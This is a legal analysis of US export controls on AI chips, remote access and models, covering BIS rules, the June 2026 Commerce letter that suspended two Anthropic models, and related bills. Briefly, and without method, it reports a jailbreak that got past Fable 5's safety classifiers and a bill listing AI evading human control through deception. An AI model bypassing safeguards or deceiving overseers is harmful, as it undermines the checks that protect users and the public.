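On the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS explained how its existing rules could apply to training. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) begins with a finding that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence end uses in D:5 countries or Macau. Unlike in 2022, BIS did not set out the steps by which chips could contribute to weapons in the two-page statement.

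BIS listed three kinds of activity that may need a licence:

- exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign cloud provider, who will use them to train models for a party with its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau;
- changing the end use or end user of chips that a cloud provider already has, so that they go to training models for such a party;
- providing support, or performing any contract, service or employment, as a US person, where the work will be used for or may assist training for such a party.

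The person must know these facts. For every item on the list, BIS also requires the person to know that the model "will be used for" a weapon of mass destruction or a military-intelligence end use or end user. Neither a Chinese customer nor a general worry about what a powerful model could do is enough to create a licence requirement under the statement.

The part about US persons applies section 744.6, and BIS cites that section's definition of support. Crowell & Moring likewise traced the statement to the existing prohibitions concerning US persons and military intelligence. BIS did not add a prohibition, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that the guidance documents BIS issued that day are not regulations. But the documents make it harder for a company that has read them to claim that it never thought to ask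 what a customer's model was for.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen hires a machine-learning engineer in Seattle to build a model that finds warships in satellite pictures. The project documents name the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department as the user. The engineer writes the training software and supervises the run. She is a US person performing a service for a party headquartered in China, and she knows that a military intelligence organisation will use the model. She therefore needs a licence, whether the chips are in Malaysia or in Oregon, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

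Section 744.6 does not require a licence if the same engineer uses the same chips to train a chatbot that answers questions about late deliveries for a Chinese online shop. Nothing she has seen suggests another use, and she knows of no weapons programme or intelligence service that the work may assist. The section would not normally require a licence for a model that schedules lorries for an ordinary Chinese army unit either. Other parts of the regulations might still restrict the chips or software she used.

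In the Oregon version of the satellite case, the chips stay in the United States, so neither of the two activities involving chips has taken place. The engineer still needs a licence for her work on the training run. BIS has therefore already taken the position that training a model can be a regulated activity of a US person, and its reasoning does not depend on the training happening overseas. But she needs the licence because the Intelligence Bureau will use the model, and BIS did not suggest in the statement that an American company training a model for itself would need one.

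### Where the statement and the regulation differ

Section 744.6 and the policy statement do not match exactly, and since the statement is only guidance, the regulation decides the difficult cases.

The policy statement and the prohibitions cover different countries. Lebanon is in D:5, but the prohibition on supporting military intelligence does not cover it, so an American could help train a model for Lebanese army intelligence without breaching that prohibition. Pakistan is not in D:5, and the policy statement never mentions Pakistani customers, but the missile prohibition applies there. An American who trained a guidance model for a Pakistani missile laboratory would therefore need a licence from BIS, unless another department already controlled the work.

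BIS's statement also uses a stricter knowledge test than the regulation does. The statement refers to knowledge that a model "will be used" for a listed purpose, while the regulation's test for services is "may assist or benefit." An engineer might know that her Chinese client sells most of its models to banks and a few to military intelligence, but not which customers will get the model she works on. She could cite the statement and argue that she did not know the model "will be used" by an intelligence service. BIS could answer that she knew her work may assist one, and the regulation would support BIS.

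Neither document sets a minimum size, and BIS's definition of training has no computing threshold. The definition could therefore cover a small model that recognises the sound of a particular submarine, even if training it took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. The lack of a threshold makes sense for a control based on the user, since a spy agency may get more from a small specialised model than from a large general one. It also means that BIS has not used the US-person power to single out frontier models.

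BIS was more restrained here than with chip factories, because it let the person doing the work judge whether that work was linked to weapons. It warned companies against "self-blinding" and referred them to lists of warning signs. But an American who makes honest enquiries and finds no link to a weapon or an intelligence service can go ahead with the training under section 744.6.

In the statement, BIS also threatens foreign companies that may be outside its reach. It may add a foreign party to the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence end uses for a D:5 or Macau party, even if the foreign party has broken no rule. Listing could hurt a cloud provider that depends on American chips more than a fine would.

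### Cloud providers and the older advice

Cloud providers rent out computers over the internet. A customer sends data and instructions to the provider's chips and gets the results back, while the chips stay where they are. For years BIS did not consider this an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that "[t]he service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS reasoned that the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user.

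BIS developed this position in three advisory opinions, which answer questions from companies. The 2009 opinion dealt with computing capacity in general. In 2011 BIS applied the same reasoning to deemed exports, where a cloud provider's foreign staff might see a customer's controlled data. In 2014 it considered software that customers use on a provider's servers without downloading it. The opinions allowed American cloud companies to sell computing power abroad without treating each login as an export.

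The advice never gave Americans much protection from the US-person controls, because an American who knowingly rented out a supercomputer for a foreign missile programme could be supporting it without exporting anything. BIS described the 2025 policy statement as an update to earlier opinions, but it could keep its reasoning about exports and still bring in American cloud companies by reminding them that section 744.6 also covers what they do for their customers.

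Foreign cloud companies were harder for BIS to regulate because most are not US persons, so the 2025 statement addressed them through their chips. A company that supplied a Malaysian provider might need a licence for the sale, and the provider might need one before it started using the chips to train models for a Chinese party. Both requirements applied only if someone knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. The statement therefore did not cover a Malaysian data centre that trained an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese company.

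Many Chinese companies apparently used that gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, as new data centres there served customers in China. Those customers could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but renting them appeared to be legal.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

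BIS released a rule against this practice in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The main provision in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new section 744.24. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer in-country advanced chips, and the servers containing them, if the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Unlike the 2025 statement, the rule does not depend on what the customer will do with a model, so even an ordinary commercial chatbot can trigger the licence requirement.

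The threshold is an "aggregate TPP" of 12 million. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing a TechCrunch report.

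That is very little for frontier training. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, a reasonable rate for a training run, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in the Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale also calls the threshold notably low, because an exception in the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence. BIS wanted to restrict running models as well as training them, and running them needs less computing power at any one time. A low threshold also makes it harder for a customer to assemble a large cluster from small contracts.

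The rule also restricts workarounds. A customer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its order between data centres that operate as a single pool, because BIS adds their capacity together. Using an intermediary may not avoid the rule either. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads access "for" a D:5 company to cover a customer from elsewhere that rents the chips and trains or supplies models for that company. If a foreign data centre refuses to give enough information about its customers, the supplier may have to treat the refusal as knowledge of a prohibited use.

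BIS made one main exception, for "commercial recommender systems". It covers tools designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest existing content, such as products or videos, and the supplier must report the arrangement. The Chinese shop's chatbot would not qualify because it writes new text.

### Operators after the export

Most export licences cover a particular shipment. BIS went further in the remote-access rule by regulating what the chips' owner does with them years later.

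A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, might lawfully acquire 5,000 H100s to serve a local bank, then agree two years later to rent 1,000 of them to a company from Hangzhou. The chips would not move and the data centre would still own them, but the operator would need a licence because those 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. If the company rented only 500, the total would be about 7.9 million and this control would not apply.

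The operator may be entirely Malaysian and have had no part in importing the chips. An American operator in Johor would be in the same position, because the data centre control has no exception for American companies, according to WilmerHale. Suppliers must help enforce the arrangement. According to National Law Review, when a sale needs no licence, they must tell the buyer that a later change to the restricted use will require authorisation from BIS.

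BIS brings this under its ordinary powers by treating the change of use as an in-country transfer. The statute gives some support for that, since a change in end use counts as a transfer even if the item does not move. BIS called the control a "logical extension" of existing restrictions on sending chips to Chinese companies.

But BIS's argument fits badly with the older advice. If a cloud provider does not ship or transmit anything to its customer, it is not obvious that it transfers its chips when a new customer logs in. The provider could say that the chips still have the same owner and the same use, which is running other people's programs for money. BIS could answer that "end use" must include the purpose of those programs, because otherwise a provider could switch chips from weather forecasting to missile design without changing their end use. The words of the statute probably favor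 BIS. However, its reading would make a large part of the cloud business a series of transfers, which few people would have expected from the 2009 opinion.

Data centres that already had Chinese customers present a more serious problem. In June 2026, BIS guidance let bona fide operators keep using their advanced chips "until further notice". The November rule gave operators above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wished to continue the service. The service does not change on the ninetieth day, so it is hard to identify a new transfer. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not specify which prohibition these licences would exempt companies from. BIS warned that companies without a licence would "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to cut off new chips than a claim that the existing service is unlawful.

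BIS also reinterpreted section 744.23, which since 2023 has restricted shipments of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that those words always covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, taking more than half the computing power. It advised companies in violation to disclose this voluntarily. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* openly mocks the claim, with some reason, since many companies had understood that renting was lawful. The wording allows BIS's reading, but a company accused over a 2024 contract would have a strong argument that it had no fair warning.

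### The legal authority for the rule

The remote-access rule almost certainly depends on BIS's power over items. In its summary, BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, the three acts in the first half of section 4812(a). It does not describe them as controlling the activities of US persons. The US-person power also could not support the whole rule, because a Malaysian company running a data centre in Malaysia with Malaysian staff is not a US person. BIS can regulate that company only because it has chips subject to US jurisdiction.

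BIS usually explains its authority for such rules in a similar way. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a separate rule from the same month, cited section 4812 for the regulation of "exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of items" and section 4813 for several powers, including a catch-all power to take other necessary action. That rule concerned the affiliates of companies on restricted lists, and it too regulated items rather than Americans' work.

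BIS could cite a wider range of reasons for the remote-access rule because it relied on its power over items, which Congress lets it use for broad national security and foreign policy purposes. It cited the danger of weapons of mass destruction, but also advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". Under the US-person power, BIS would have had to connect the work to one of the six subjects in section 4812, and a private Chinese company spreading disinformation might not fit any of them.

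Even with the item power, BIS's authority is open to doubt. According to WilmerHale, the agency appears to be extending its claimed authority from the export of chips to a service that foreigners provide with them. BIS previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it once thought it needed new legislation. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, so this support doesn't prove BIS lacked the power, but the government would still find it awkward to explain in court.

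In an unusual announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's main forum for security policy. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

### Data centres inside the United States

The rule seems to be aimed at data centres outside the United States, though some descriptions of it are broad enough to include American ones. BIS refers repeatedly to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a control on operators at non-US data centres, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes restrictions on chips once they are physically outside the United States. But BIS also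 refers to data centres "wherever located", and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) uses the phrase "in any jurisdiction".

The narrower description is right in practice, whatever "wherever located" was meant to add. The new section requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. None of these happens when a data centre in Virginia buys chips from a supplier in Texas, imports them from a factory in Taiwan or later rents them to a new customer.

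Computing capacity in the United States might occasionally affect whether chips abroad need a licence. If a company ran data centres in Virginia and Johor as one pool, BIS could perhaps count both towards the threshold for the Johor chips, though the Virginia chips would still not need a licence.

As a result, BIS regulates a Chinese company's use of rented chips more strictly in Malaysia than in Virginia. The company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia to train a commercial model without triggering the remote-access rule. Under section 744.6, the Americans running the data centre would still need a licence if they knew that the work may assist a listed weapons programme or military intelligence service. They would also have to consider the ordinary controls on any software or technology they sent to the customer. If they had no such knowledge and sent nothing controlled, the November rule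 would give BIS no basis to stop the training run.

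## The June 2026 export control letter to Anthropic

Five months before BIS issued the remote-access rule, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to keep two of them from foreigners. But Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including users in the United States. The shutdown is probably the closest ECRA has come to limiting AI inside the country, although Anthropic had finished training both models before the letter arrived.

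### From launch to shutdown

The government had just chosen a voluntary approach to powerful new models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could ask whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model", a category based on advanced cyber capabilities. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

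Officials may not read section 3 of the order, which sets up the framework, as authorising mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. But this limit applies only to section 3. Elsewhere in the order the President preserved departments' existing legal authority, so Commerce could still act under ECRA.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked the requests, and an older model answered most of those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The classifiers also screened for attempts at distillation, which means using a strong model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic removed the cybersecurity safeguards from Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders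 and infrastructure providers.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence to export, reexport or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the order covered foreign nationals in the United States, even those on Anthropic's staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why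 the restrictions were necessary.

The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit one. Lutnick's letter offered no evidence to the contrary.

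They also seem to have disagreed about what should trigger a control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible standards. BIS could control a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, which would keep controls rare. Or it could control any model with a sensitive capability, on the argument that no government can take a capability back once it has spread. I find that argument fairly strong, but nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive, so the second standard would let Commerce send a similar letter to any leading developer.

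### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

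OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners the same day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. HSF Kramer cites press reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release.

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and the company restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them early, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

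In effect, Commerce used a licence requirement to bargain for safety commitments that the published export rules did not require. Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court, though one of its customers filed a lawsuit.

### The two grounds in the letter

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on two provisions:

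- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), under which it can set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security;
- 15 CFR 744.22(b), under which BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer an item because there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries.

Both are item controls, so neither allows Commerce to require a licence for training or running a model in the United States unless an item leaves the country or reaches a foreign person. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter covered the usual exports, reexports, in-country transfers and deemed exports. Neither that account nor Mayer Brown's mentions section 744.6, the rule on US persons' activities.

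Before the letter became public, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed instead to BIS's power to send letters about weapons of mass destruction, which it had used fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. Military intelligence was a more natural ground for a letter about a model with strong hacking skills, because those skills are more useful for spying than for building such weapons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities give BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

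The letter's geographic scope is harder to defend. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick required a licence worldwide, including for a user in Denmark. Mayer Brown calls such a requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The government's best reply is probably that there is a risk of "diversion". A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a Danish company, or a Danish user could pass on the model's answers. This risk might justify checks on foreign customers in many countries, but it is a weak reason to cut off every Danish customer, let alone a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic had already hired and vetted.

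The emerging-technology ground has a procedural problem. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick from four House members of both parties, asks whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice process that the members say section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. If they are right, Commerce could not name a product in a letter and control it as an emerging technology the same day.

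The statute allows interim controls, so Commerce can act before it finishes writing a regulation. But this provision does not settle whether Commerce can also skip the earlier step of identifying the technology. If it cannot, the order would have to rest on the military-intelligence ground alone.

### Whether access is an export

Both grounds require an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and it is far from clear that using a model over the internet involves any of these. Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might have meant to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

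Model weights fit the law best, because if Anthropic copied them to a server in Toronto, or gave a Canadian employee in California access to the files, it would be sharing something that looks very much like controlled technology. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights would affect some of Anthropic's staff and almost none of its users.

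Even the argument about weights is incomplete, because information counts as technology only if someone needs it for some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Commerce did not identify one in the letter. The AI Diffusion Rule had avoided this problem by giving weights their own entry on the control list, but BIS had already stopped enforcing the rule.

The government's best case probably rests on the model's answers. The regulations cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and information necessary to develop or use those items can also be controlled technology. If Fable 5 explains to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might be controlled technology, and Anthropic has plainly released it to that user. This theory does not depend on treating a login as the transfer of a model.

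However, it would justify blocking only dangerous answers, and most of what people ask a chatbot for is not dangerous. To defend a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate requests for hacking tools from harmless ones, such as homework help. That depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter was aimed at the models themselves, not at particular answers, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

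Commerce could also argue that access to Fable 5 may eventually reveal much of what its weights contain, if a foreign laboratory can use distillation, asking the model enough questions to train a close imitation. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing this danger, because it has reported large-scale distillation attempts and built a classifier to stop them.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule covers the release of source code but excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes reverse-engineer the source code from it. If that possibility does not make releasing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn a chatbot conversation into one.

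The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because a company that sends object code out of the United States does export it. Anthropic had a different argument about those users, that it sent them answers and kept the model in the United States. BIS had also told cloud companies for years that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and a bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reasonably takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power.

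In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Dilyn Loveless presents a broader version of the government's case, in which export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a good argument for having such a control, but Congress gave BIS power over the movement of items, and a capability that people use remotely is not obviously an item that moves.

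I think the critics have the better argument about ordinary users, especially those inside the United States. BIS did not treat access as an export in its November rule either, and regulated the data centres' chips instead. The government's position is much stronger for foreign employees who handle a model's weights, some of whom do the training.

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). The letter had gone out without an interagency review. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, did not have to approve an is-informed letter.

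That is easier to defend if the order was based on section 744.22 rather than section 4817, because the House members' complaint about the missing process concerned emerging technologies. Kessler's answer does not resolve that complaint. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected more generally that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

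Kessler also denied that Commerce had acted because of a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said it had evaluated "the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, does that kind of assessment. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is harder to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide order, though CAISI may have been less sure on 12 June than at the end of the month.

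Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under the voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the President's June order. A developer that declines the voluntary review therefore has to consider that it may receive a letter on the day it releases its model. For this reason, HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary.

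The threat depends on the company releasing the model, though. Kessler spoke of limiting dissemination, and a company that trains a model and keeps it in-house has not disseminated it. The company might still cooperate during training to avoid trouble later, since few companies would spend heavily on a model they expect the government to block.

### The effect on people who build models

The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also stopped Americans from using the models because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. The company may already be solving this practical problem. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in the interim to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With good records and a little more time, a company that received the same letter could cut off its foreign users and keep serving everyone else.

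A training team does not present the same difficulty, because an employer can find out its staff's nationalities. If Commerce sent such a letter about a model still in training, the company could identify which engineers needed a licence and take them off the project. Under the terms of the June letter, US citizens and permanent residents working in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, could keep using and developing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. When Anthropic announced the shutdown for its users, it did not mention any halt to development.

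Removing the foreign staff could still do serious damage. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and might eventually make it much harder for American AI companies to hire from abroad. A laboratory that depended heavily on foreign engineers might have to slow or postpone a training run. But the law would not forbid the run, and a company with enough American staff could continue it.

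A US-person control would work very differently. Suppose BIS had told all US persons at Anthropic that they needed a licence to work on training such models, and had the authority to require one. The table compares this hypothetical control with the letter.

| Who is working on the model | Under the letter of 12 June | Under a US-person control on training |
|---|---|---|
| A US citizen or permanent resident in San Francisco | No licence needed | Needs a licence |
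| A French researcher on a work visa in San Francisco | Anthropic needs a licence to release the model to her | Needs a licence while she is in the United States |
| A US citizen in London | Anthropic needs a licence to send the model there | Needs a licence |
| A French researcher in Paris | Anthropic needs a licence to release the model to him | Needs no licence himself, because he is not a US person |

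In the San Francisco office, the letter restricted the French researcher but not her American colleagues. The US-person control would bind all of them, as well as the company itself, and the company could not avoid it by changing who works on the project. The government would need this kind of control to stop a training run in Virginia with an all-American staff.

The government was worried in June about foreigners using a finished model, and item controls were the obvious tool for that. To use section 744.6, BIS would have had to say that Anthropic's work could involve support for a listed weapons programme or a military intelligence organisation, which would have been an odd thing to tell a company whose models were helping to defend American infrastructure. The fact that Commerce didn't use section 744.6 therefore doesn't show that it doubted the section could apply.

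## Bills to extend the Act to AI systems and remote access

In May 2024, two years before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress introduced the ENFORCE Act to give BIS clearer authority over AI models. Its sponsor, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that BIS could stop advanced chips from reaching China but "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", as quoted in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. But his bill went well beyond exports. Read literally, it would have let the President control the work of Americans who train a model in Virginia for their own company.

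In January 2026 the House passed a different bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns foreigners who use American technology over the internet. A company challenging a limit on training could cite both bills as evidence that Congress does not think ECRA already covers AI systems or remote access.

### A seventh subject for the US-person power

The *ENFORCE Act*, as introduced in the U.S. Congress (2024), would in effect have added AI to section 4812 as a seventh subject for controls on Americans' activities. It would have let the President control "the activities of United States persons, wherever located" if they related to "specific covered artificial intelligence systems" or to certain emerging technologies. The President "shall" act on the existing subjects, but the bill used "may" for AI, so an administration could have left the power unused.

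The bill also let the President require US persons to get a Commerce licence before exporting a covered system, or before "other activities that may support the design, development, production, use" or repair of one. This wording seems to fit training very well, since training is the main step in developing a model.

Neither power required a foreign customer, a foreign country or a weapon, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee was plainly thinking about China. Its example of a US-person control, in the *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), is a requirement that American AI companies carry out security checks before collaborating with laboratories linked to the Chinese military.

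The new power might still have required a foreign element, because the President could use it only to carry out the policies at the start of ECRA, and much of that section concerns the export and release of items. A company training a model for itself could have argued that a licence requirement served none of those policies. The government would have replied that they also include preserving American military superiority, and courts tend to read such general aims broadly.

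### Which models the bill covered

The bill defined an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of AI, including the model weights. A system was "covered" if it performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to do so. The bill gave three examples of such capabilities:

- making it much easier to design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction;
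- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

Safeguards would not have exempted a model from the definition, so Claude Fable 5 would probably have been a covered system despite its classifiers.

The definition also included any system that "can reasonably be expected to exhibit" these capabilities, for example because it resembled models in which they had emerged unexpectedly. This matters for training because nobody can test a model before it exists. If a company planned a larger version of a model that could already break into computer networks, BIS would have had good grounds for treating the new model as covered before training began.

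The bill gave Commerce a year to replace this definition with its own, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, and allowed it to revise the new definition later. The bill contained no computing threshold and required Commerce only to consider "technical and non-technical factors", so Commerce would largely have decided the scope of its own power.

The bill was ambiguous about whether the government had to identify an AI system as essential to national security under section 4817 before requiring a licence for it. Four House members later accused Lutnick of skipping the section 4817 process. In *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, described the covered systems as ones "identified as essential". But the licensing provision listed AI systems separately from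 emerging technologies and applied that condition only to the technologies. The better reading therefore seems to be that BIS could have required a licence for an AI model without going through the process.

### The vote and the objections

The committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

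Civil liberties groups mainly worried about open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for others to download. In a letter sent the day before the vote, the ACLU (2024) and three other groups pointed out that anything published online is available abroad, so a power to stop exports of a model can also be used to stop its publication. The EAR exclude published software, but only if people may pass it on without restriction. Many developers attach conditions, such as a ban on harmful uses, so their models might not qualify.

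The groups also objected on First Amendment grounds, because a federal appeals court had held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech. They thought the bill's definition was too loose to survive close review, since the three dangers it listed were only examples.

Supporters replied in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024) that BIS already exempts open-source technology and does not treat publication as an export. This reply does not answer the point about models released with conditions. It also overlooks the bill's text, which covered exports of items "not subject to control under this subchapter", a phrase broad enough to include published models. BIS could have kept its exemption, but the new licensing power would not have required it to.

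The software trade association SIIA raised more practical objections in *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024). It warned that licensing would delay American releases and help foreign competitors. It added that engineers keep adjusting a model, so a licence for one version might have little relevance to the next, and that there was no agreed way to measure the risks. SIIA wanted Congress to wait for the results of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

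Neither the ACLU nor SIIA warned that BIS might require licenses for AI training itself. Both were looking for reasons to oppose the bill, so their silence on this point suggests that few people at the time saw the bill as a control on domestic work.

It is unclear whether any member has reintroduced the ENFORCE Act since, but the bill does not seem to be a priority for people who want tighter controls. In June 2026 a group of policy experts asked congressional leaders to put five AI export measures into the annual defence bill. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) does not list the ENFORCE Act among the five.

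### The Remote Access Security Act

The experts did ask for the Remote Access Security Act, which Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in April 2025. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024. It passed Lawler's bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

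The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it, would define "remote access" in ECRA as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition would apply only if the Commerce Secretary determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would add remote access to section 4812(a) as a third power, beside those over the movement of items and over Americans' activities. It would leave the six subjects unchanged.

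This would have greatly helped Commerce in its dispute with Anthropic, because the government would no longer have needed to argue that a foreign customer's login was an export. It would still have had to show that Fable 5 was an "item".

The House version could also affect training inside the United States, because a foreign person does not have to be abroad. A French researcher on a work visa in San Francisco who logs into chips in Virginia fits the definition. Most engineers use chips remotely, so after a determination by the Secretary, BIS could require licences for most of the foreign nationals on an American training team. Deemed-export rules already cover them if they receive controlled technology or source code, but the bill would let BIS control their use of the chips as well.

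The Senate version, S. 3519, is narrower. Congress Docket, a bill tracker, summarises it as covering "foreign persons of concern", such as Chinese companies, who use cloud infrastructure from outside the United States. The House text has no such limit, although Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill covered foreign persons "of concern", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Neither version would cover a training run staffed only by Americans.

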